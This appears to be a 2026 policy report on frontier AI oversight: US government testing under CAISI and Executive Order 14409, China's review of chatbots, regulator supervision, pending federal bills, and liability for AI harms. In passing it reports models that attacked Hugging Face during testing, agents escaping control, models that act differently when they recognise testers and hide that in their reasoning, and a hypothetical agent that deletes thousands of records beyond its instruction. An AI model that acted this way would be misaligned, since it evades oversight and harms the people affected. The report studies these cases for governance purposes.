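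Some objections came from the president's own party. In a letter published by his office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek could help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

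Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report on a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. But officials could withhold the dangerous details and still publish which model CAISI tested, for how long, and whether the developer fixed the problems. Without that information, a hospital cannot tell whether the test was careful or hurried.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that White House officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of their offices. If political staff can influence an evaluation, they could help a favoured company or hold back one they dislike, and outsiders would struggle to detect either when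 the results are secret.

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make the institute harder to abolish, but developers would still not have to hand over their models.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration's main response to dangerous models grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials spent weeks arguing over what to do. According to Tech Policy Press, some publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before they are sold. President Trump rejected a draft order on 21 May. On 2 June he signed a narrower one, which cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30, Tom's Hardware reported.

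Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three parts:

- Several agencies must develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
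- Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". They also work with the government to choose those partners.
- Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or advance permission for releasing a model.

Early access is useful even if the government never blocks a release. Suppose a new model can find hidden flaws in hospital software. If a few trusted organisations get the model a month before everyone else, they can find and repair some of those flaws before criminals have the same tool. The order mentions rural hospitals among the organisations the government could help obtain such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

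However, the order does not define "covered frontier model" or provide new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days were too short. It also notes that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

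Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu proposes asking federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models, and having NIST publish the qualifications for a trusted partner. These centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because they do not depend on AI developers for money but already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking.

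### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the early August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests, which companies may decline, assess whether models can carry out cyberattacks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

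The White House had still not released the document by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed details the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

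The test questions have to stay secret so that developers can't train models to pass, but the government could publish the review procedure without revealing them. It could explain how a company asks for a review, how long the review takes and how the company can object to the result.

### Is it a licence in practice?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Conner, who wrote the article, is a vice president at the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank that published it. His case rests largely on how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

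On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the Fable controls as a ban on foreigners using the model. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

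Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said it had planned a wider launch but had limited access at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

Conner argues that the administration now sets the standard for a model, influences who gets it early, and decides when the public may have it. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find it hard to refuse a request. He also worries that, because the rules are secret, an administration could favour one political party by giving it early access to a powerful model as a trusted partner and denying it to the other.

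The argument also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a "de facto involuntary" system of advance approval. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

The administration's order, however, expressly rules out a licence, and officials describe the tests as an invitation to companies. Defenders of the approach told Gold that fixed rules could soon be out of date because the technology is changing so quickly. They also think it makes sense to divide the work among several departments, since AI affects so many industries. A White House official said the president's team was balancing innovation and security.

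Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the lack of rules and of any independent check on the president. In an ordinary licensing system, a company can read the conditions, get reasons for a refusal and appeal to a court.

The government's action against Anthropic shows how much those protections matter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the action apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a way around Fable's safeguards, and argues that the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for deciding that a model was too dangerous. Anthropic said the response was overblown and had no basis in technical facts. The government's specialist testers at CAISI seem to have tested the model days before the action, but their results had little influence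 on the decision to force it off the market.

The legal basis was doubtful too. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export-control law is a strained fit. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled goods, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

Both of Conner's main examples date from before the framework was complete, so they are better evidence of what the government can do to a developer by other means than of how the framework works. Those other means remain available, which gives a company a strong reason to cooperate. Better evidence about the framework would be a case in which a developer declined a review, released a covered model anyway and suffered no retaliation. While the framework stays secret, outsiders may not know that a company has declined. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would replace this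 uncertainty with an explicit licence.

### The dispute over who tests first

In late September 2026 the White House also intervened in British testing. It wanted American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute did, "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The companies did not object, according to a Politico report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1.

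That was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model, as Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House's request may therefore not explain both refusals.

Reports differ on what the administration asked for. In Stan's account, Britain would have to go second. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph, the administration had asked companies not to share new models with the institute before release. The difference matters because an institute that goes second can still find faults in time for the developer to fix them, but if it must wait for the public release, criminals may find them first.

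Having the United States test first may improve security, because each new group with access to an unreleased model adds some risk of a leak. But the British institute has more testers, and system cards show that it has found faults CAISI may have missed. Delaying the British tests could make American users less safe as well.

The administration reversed its decision in October, and The Straits Times reported that developers could again give Britain early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was by then preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation. The reversal gave Britain no legal right to see an American model, so another request from Washington could end its access again.

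### China's review of public AI services

China's government can keep an AI service off the market. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, a company needs this registration before it opens a chatbot to the public.

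The company usually does the first round of testing itself or hires a specialist. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which reviews them before the national office does. Officials may also question the chatbot themselves.

In 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a technical document that lists 31 risks. They include discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial wrongdoing, but the first group concerns political content, such as material that encourages people to overthrow the state. A company testing its model needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In the main manual test, it puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which passes if at least 90 per cent of its answers are acceptable.

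| Review | Main subject | When it takes place | Can the reviewer stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Hacking, biological and chemical risks | Before and after release, by agreement | No |
| Order 14409 framework | Hacking | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not under the order, but the government has used other powers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Security and safety risks | Often before release, by agreement | No |
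| China's registration | Political content, discrimination, privacy and other harms | Before a service opens to the public | Yes |

The Chinese government has the firm legal power that the American and British institutes lack, but it uses much of it to control what people can read. A government that can block a model for helping with a cyberattack could also block one for criticising the government. A democratic country that adopted a similar power would need to limit the grounds for refusal and let companies challenge decisions in court.

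The Chinese measures also exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore use a new model internally without going through this review.

### What a test before release misses

The American framework has a similar gap. Its 30-day period is counted back from the date a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners, so it might never begin if a company keeps its strongest model for its own staff. Developers may consult the government about models still in development, and CAISI has tested some unreleased ones, but the company decides which models to show. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them itself, so a government test just before release would have come too late.

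Government testers, like private auditors, may face models that behave differently when they recognise a tester. As Krywko reported, newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they have recognised someone, so officials who read that reasoning may miss the problem.

The possibility that a model recognises a test weakens a reassuring result much more than a worrying one. Officials know a model can break into a simulated hospital network once it has done so in a test. If it fails, they can't be sure whether it lacked the ability or behaved differently because it recognised the test, even if they had access to a version without safeguards.

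Even an accurate test result goes out of date. If a developer updates its model every two weeks, a 30-day review of the first version would end after the third had come out.

CAISI's agreements already allow it to test a model after release. It could repeat its most important tests after a major update, or buy access as an ordinary customer and check whether the public version behaves like the one it examined. But buying access would not let it test a model that runs only inside the company.

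## What would continuous supervision by a regulator add?

CAISI needs a company's agreement to examine a model that runs only inside that company, but a supervisor would not. Supervision is regulation by officials who follow particular firms continuously, with powers to obtain information and discretion to act on it. American banks and nuclear plants have been supervised this way for decades, and Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that frontier developers should be too.

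### When supervision is justified

Supervisors can obtain private information without opening a formal investigation. They read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at every level. They can then give informal advice, require a change, delay a launch or take formal enforcement action.

California's officials had no such access to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to the state, they needed a formal investigation to learn how often the company had lost control of agents. A supervisor could have asked for the full count at any time.

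Under Wills's plan, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The regulator would begin by collecting regular reports and passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If serious risks appeared, officials could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

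That is a lot of power to give officials, and Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a strict test for it. A government should use supervision only where:

- no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim
- the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion
- supervision could actually achieve it

Wills argues that frontier AI meets the test for supervision, partly for the reasons others give for starting with disclosure: the technology changes too fast for fixed rules, and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Companies also know far more about the technology than governments do. Supervision lets officials build knowledge first and tighten their demands later.

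The hardest claim to establish is that only continuous supervision would work. SB 53 did not produce a report on the Hugging Face attack, but a legislature could widen the reporting duty and add compulsory audits. Nobody has yet tried that combination on a frontier developer. Wills's argument is most convincing for dangers that arise between scheduled checks and that no drafter thought to list.

### How it works in banks and nuclear plants

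In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures to their supervisors, who spend most of their time reading them. Supervisors also meet the bank's directors and specialists regularly, and might ask a manager how they decided to accept a particular risk. They mostly check whether the bank manages its own risks well, and examine the underlying data when something looks wrong.

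Nuclear supervision relies more on physical presence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, where they have their own offices and can observe work unannounced.

| | Large US bank | US nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| What supervisors see in an ordinary week | Figures on lending, trading, cash and risk limits; meetings with managers | The control room, operators' logs, maintenance work and faults that staff have reported |
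| What the regulator can order | Fix a weakness by a set date, stop a practice, remove an executive | Make repairs, accept extra inspections, shut the reactor down |
| How the company can object | Appeal within the agency; contest a formal order at a hearing and then in court | Dispute a serious finding with the commission's staff; ask for a hearing on an order and then go to court |

Few disagreements between banks and regulators reach a judge, because a bank that fights over a small matter will face the same officials next month. In an emergency, American bank regulators can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to suspend it.

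Supervisors don't always need to work on site. Some American bank supervisors work in the banks' offices, but British ones mostly do not. Most of the evidence at an AI developer is digital, so officials could read much of it elsewhere and visit when they need to examine a model's weights.

### An example at an AI developer

Suppose a developer's own engineers have been using a new model since April to write software. The company plans to sell it in September.

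1. **A routine report shows a change.** Every Monday the developer sends its supervisor the results of a fixed set of tests. On 4 May the model broke into 3 of 20 simulated company networks. On 11 May, after more training, it broke into 14.
2. **The supervisor asks for more information.** The next day the supervisor requests the model's logs and interviews the engineer who runs it. The answers show that 600 employees can use the model and that it can reach the internet.
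3. **Officials check the result.** Two of the supervisor's colleagues repeat the test on the company's premises, so the weights never leave the building. The model breaks into 13 networks, and the company's monitoring software misses four of the 13 attacks.
4. **The supervisor makes an informal request.** On 13 May the supervisor asks the company to disconnect the model from the internet and limit it to 30 employees until the monitoring works. The company accepts the limit on staff but refuses to disconnect the model, because that would delay its September launch by six weeks.
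5. **The agency issues an order.** On 15 May it orders the company to disconnect the model immediately. The order gives reasons and sets a condition for ending it: the monitoring software must catch 20 out of 20 staged attacks while an official watches.
6. **The company can challenge the order.** It has ten days to ask a court to suspend the order, but has to comply in the meantime.

The process takes four days from the report. Under SB 53, the company could have waited until its next quarterly summary to tell California about the risk, and the state could not have used the law to disconnect the model. CAISI would have seen the model only if the company had offered it, and an annual auditor might have arrived after the launch.

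The supervisor in this example still depends on the company for the first report. A developer could test a weaker version of the model, or managers could privately agree to keep a result out of the logs. Officials would therefore need to choose some tests themselves and interview staff without their managers present. A company that misled them would risk much closer scrutiny.

### Silicon Valley Bank

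Supervisors can also find a problem but act on it too late. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve had supervised the bank throughout. In its own review, published that April, it counted 31 open warnings about the bank's safety and soundness, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued a formal finding on them only in November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they did so. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

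These officials had both the information and the powers that Wills recommends, so the failure counts against the idea that supervision will reliably work. It does not show how often supervision fails. Much of supervisors' work is confidential, and the public is more likely to hear of a bank that collapsed than of one that corrected a mistake after a warning.

A developer could get into trouble faster than a bank. One precaution would be to attach consequences to delay. For example, if a company had not fixed a serious weakness within 30 days, the law could automatically restrict the model unless a senior official gave written reasons for waiting. The supervisor could no longer simply do nothing, but would otherwise keep its discretion.

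### Objections to supervision

Supervisors who work closely with a company may come to see its interests as their own, or may hope for a job there. AI companies can pay far more than a government, which makes this kind of capture a greater danger. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* lists remedies from other industries, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they have supervised. Supervisors can also examine one issue across several companies at once, which makes it easier to notice when a colleague has been lenient with one of them.

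These remedies have drawbacks. A long wait could leave too few qualified supervisors, just as cooling-off periods could leave too few auditors. Five years is also a very long posting in AI, where a supervisor could grow close to a company over several generations of models.

Critics of supervision also worry that discretion lets officials treat companies arbitrarily, as the government arguably treated Anthropic in June 2026. A company may struggle to comply when it can't predict what officials will demand.

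A law could reduce this risk by listing the dangers that justify an order and letting companies appeal quickly. Outsiders would still find it hard to judge the supervisor, because officials may promise confidentiality so that companies share secrets more freely. The supervisor could at least publish how many orders it issued, why it issued them, and how many the courts overturned.

Finding enough experts may be the most immediate obstacle. If the government supervised six developers with teams the size of those the Federal Reserve used, it would need 90 to 120 people, or three to four times CAISI's staff. Supervised firms usually pay for their supervision through fees, so the money need not come from taxpayers. Salaries would probably still be lower than at the developers. Wills expects some talented people to accept lower pay in return for public service and real authority. CAISI cannot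 offer that authority because it has no power to issue orders.

Continuous supervision could also lead to leaks, because a supervisor that held secrets from every frontier developer would attract spies. Officials can reduce this danger by working on the developer's premises, as auditors can. They would also rarely need details of a company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

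Finally, Wills warns that politicians may keep adding duties until supervisors neglect the worst dangers, so he would leave other problems to other regulators. A supervisor with that narrow job would do little for the patient whom the hospital's chatbot told to wait three weeks, and someone else would still have to check medical advice.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A law also has to specify which companies or models it covers. Many proposals base this on the amount of computing used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing it on the company instead. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

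Computing thresholds have become a worse guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although training it almost certainly took fewer than the 10^26 operations that California lawmakers had proposed as a threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult, because it is unclear whether a company should include failed training runs or the computing it used to generate training data.

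Some dangers have little to do with any one model. A company might let a spy steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A change that looks harmless can also add risk, such as connecting two existing models that are more dangerous together. A rule that applies to each "new model" also leads to arguments about what counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a covered company to report at regular intervals and before any decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whatever the company calls it.

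They also don't think a law should apply only after a model has shown a dangerous ability. If it did, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

They compare AI services with medicines and bank products. American law regulates a drug mainly as a product, because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures. A bank's product, however, can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. An AI service is closer to the bank's product, since its safety depends on monitoring, security and updates that continue after release.

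A company could try to escape the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the attempt would be obvious because only five to ten American firms are near the frontier. Cheap but dangerous models are a more serious problem. If a company spending $100 million could build a model that helped make biological weapons, it would fall below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this beyond investing heavily in society's defences.

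The proposal specifies who is regulated but leaves open how strictly. It could lead to disclosure rules, supervision like that of a nuclear plant, or something in between. SB 53 already combines the approaches by setting thresholds for both computing and revenue.

### The three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

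| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | New bill, announced on 3 December | Revised version of a July bill |
| Who evaluates the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
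| Main demand on developers | Meet government safety standards before using a model internally or releasing it | Get approval before releasing a model | Undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Wills describes, because officials would work inside the companies and have wide discretion. They would have tested the model in the example before the engineers began using it in April. The sponsors' outline also includes civil penalties and emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A separate part of the draft would make developers liable for some of their models' actions.

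MONITOR's approval requirement gives the government a definite chance to refuse, but it applies at release, and in the example the danger appeared four months earlier. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies". The value of his bill may depend on how often its verifiers look inside a company between releases.

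FRONTIER leaves developers the most discretion. According to BillTrack50's summary of the July version, private verifiers would check whether the largest developers' own frameworks dealt adequately with catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without binding standards, a supervisor has less basis for challenging a company that insists its precautions are good enough.

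SAFE is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing such research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The SAFE draft would let the United States restrict its own companies without waiting for an international agreement.

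A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. Officials could cap the computing power a company used in a month and check its records. To cap the growth of capabilities, they would need a trusted way to measure it, and a model may improve suddenly in one skill while barely changing in others.

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If it became law in January 2027, the main system would start in July 2028. A new agency needs time to hire and write standards, but it could begin by placing a few evaluators in the largest companies and extend the system as the agency grew.

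### The case against the bills

Companies would have to satisfy a federal regulator as well as California, New York and Illinois. The July version of FRONTIER still overrode some state laws, and one of its supporters, Representative Scott Peters, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Overriding state laws also draws opposition. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, objected to it in an earlier draft because a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

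Strict regulation could also make the United States lose whatever lead it has over China. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat this as an open question, since some rules might protect the lead, for example by making algorithms harder to steal. The risk is greatest if the approval system is slow or requires a full review of every minor update.

Anthropic has offered Congress a narrower alternative. Politico obtained the confidential draft bill in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the details. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.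 Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a danger. The draft would also override some state laws.

A narrow power protects companies from the kind of arbitrary action that Anthropic experienced in June, and the company called its proposals "sensible policies". But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The draft would probably also have prevented the order in the example, because the supervisor knew that the model could break into networks and that the monitoring missed some attacks, but could not have shown that 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was imminent.

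Many safety and consumer groups instead want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. They asked for both in a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September. They would regard the revised FRONTIER Act as too weak on binding standards, even though it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

Any of the three proposals that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. That leaves little time, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

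## How should responsibility be divided among developers, users and regulators?

The three federal bills put most of their duties on developers. But harm from AI often depends on decisions by several organisations, including regulators, who may have approved the model. Two arguments that predate today's chatbots explain why it can be hard to hold any of them responsible.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson thought it a mistake to blame only the person at the top, or to blame everyone together. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

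Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects several common excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is not valid, because everyone involved could say the same, leaving nobody responsible. Ignorance does not excuse someone who was negligent. To be held responsible, an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

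Thompson accepts that the harm in a large disaster may far exceed the faults of everyone involved. He proposes appointing people in advance to find and correct weaknesses in how an organisation works. If they neglect that job, it will be clear whom to blame, however many people contributed to the accident.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described cases in which nobody could have foreseen or controlled what a machine did. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operator can control the machine because the manual explains how it will behave, but nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

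Matthias imagined lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame anyone who lacked control over the machine. He also doubted that human supervision could solve this problem, since people often use such machines because no expert is available or because events move too fast for an expert to follow.

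The gap is probably narrower than this example suggests. Nobody can predict which file an AI agent will wrongly delete, but Brundage and colleagues list the deletion of important files among the risks an auditor should examine. On Thompson's view of ignorance, being unable to predict a particular mistake does not excuse a developer that knows about that kind of mistake. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

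Regulators have also refused to accept the gap as an excuse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch tax authority system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data-protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its output.

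### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people sometimes blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for such a failure despite having had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation.

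One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in a critical tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut the reactor down. Early news coverage still focused on human error in the control room.

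Elish argues that blaming the operators drew attention away from the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their choices, though she does not claim that the operators made no mistakes. A hospital receptionist who passed on a chatbot's bad advice could be blamed in the same way.

### One accident, four grounds for responsibility

Suppose a payroll company pays for access to an AI model and uses it to build an agent that maintains customers' files. An employee tells the agent to "clear out the closed accounts". One customer, a restaurant, has closed for the winter. The agent treats the restaurant's account as closed and permanently deletes 4,200 pay records.

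The developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes deleted more than the tester wanted, but the developer had not told its customers. To save time, the payroll company had let the agent delete records without asking anyone. The employee didn't know the agent could do this.

There are at least four grounds for deciding who is responsible: control, knowledge, benefit, and the ability to prevent the harm at least cost.

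| Ground | Developer | Payroll company | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Shaped how the model interprets vague instructions | Chose what the agent could do without permission | Chose the words of one instruction |
| Knowledge | Knew that the model sometimes deleted too much | Knew that deletion was permanent | Knew what "closed" was supposed to mean |
| Benefit | Earns fees from every business that uses the model | Saves staff time | Gains little beyond an easier afternoon |
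| Cheapest way to prevent the harm | Warn customers, or make the model ask before large deletions | Keep deleted records for 30 days | Check the records by hand |

The employee is the least responsible on all four grounds. Clearer wording would have helped, but checking all 4,200 records by hand would have taken more than 23 hours at 20 seconds each. The payroll company bears substantial responsibility on every ground, because even a perfectly designed agent might misunderstand an instruction, and the company had no way to recover the records.

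Whether the developer or the payroll company is more responsible depends on which ground is used. The company had more control over the agent's permissions, but the developer knew more about the model's fault. Benefit is hard to compare, because the company gains more from this particular agent but the developer earns money from thousands of them. Benefit also doesn't show who behaved badly, so it may be a better reason for making someone pay when nobody was at fault.

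Whether the developer or the company using its model can prevent harm more cheaply depends on whether one considers a single accident or all of them. Suppose a model deletes a company's records. The company could have prevented the loss by keeping deleted records for 30 days, at a cost of $500, while the developer would have had to spend $200,000 to make the model ask before large deletions. For this accident, the company's fix is far cheaper. But if 10,000 businesses use the model and each needs its own $500 fix, they will spend $5 million in total, while the developer could protect them all for $200,000.

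Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each organisation's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but would still hold the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft, a major AI supplier, funded their research. The company would benefit from leaving primary responsibility with customers, though not from the researchers' proposal to bring suppliers under the same regulation.

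They do not explain how to weigh conflicting grounds. The payroll case may not require a choice between them, because the developer and the company failed in different ways. Neither failure excuses the other, so the developer should answer for withholding a warning and the company for giving the agent a dangerous permission.

### How the EU AI Act assigns duties

The EU AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model or system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The payroll company would probably be both a provider and a deployer, because it built the agent and uses it. The Act places a deployer's duties on the company rather than on the employee who types the instruction.

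| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model's training and testing, and tell businesses that build on it what it can and can't do |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Show that the system meets the Act's safety requirements before anyone uses it |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the data it puts in, keep logs, and suspend use if the system may pose a risk |
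| Business that modifies a high-risk system | Take on the provider's duties if the change is substantial |

A business also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. This stops a company from adapting a general chatbot to screen job applicants and then referring every complaint to the original developer.

Under the European Commission's guidance, a business that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the change. This test is easy to apply, but computing is a poor measure of danger because a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards.

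In the payroll case, the Act's information-sharing rule is probably the most useful. It would have required the developer to tell the company about the model's limitations, which should have included its tendency to delete too much. An agent that tidies files is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the deployer's duties in the table would not apply. The company would still be responsible for the lost personal data under data-protection law.

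Reed and colleagues point out, however, that a developer can document known biases in its training data but cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Each bank has to assess its own risks.

### What the supply chain hides

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the US president on telecommunications policy. Its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) recommends that developers tell deployers about a model's intended uses, and that deployers report back on how they changed the model and what effects it had. With such reports, the developer could have warned the payroll company if another business had already lost files to the same fault.

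People who commented on NTIA's work disagreed about where to concentrate oversight. Some wanted to focus on developers, who make critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, preferred to focus on the businesses that use AI, because it thought their decisions affect society most. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable, but left the exact division of responsibility to others.

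It may be hard to find out who could have prevented a harm, because many products depend on a chain of companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that often no company controls the whole chain, and each may know little about companies only one or two steps away. The chain can even change with each use. For example, if software detects a face in a video, it may send the image to another company's service to identify the person, and that service may rely on further suppliers.

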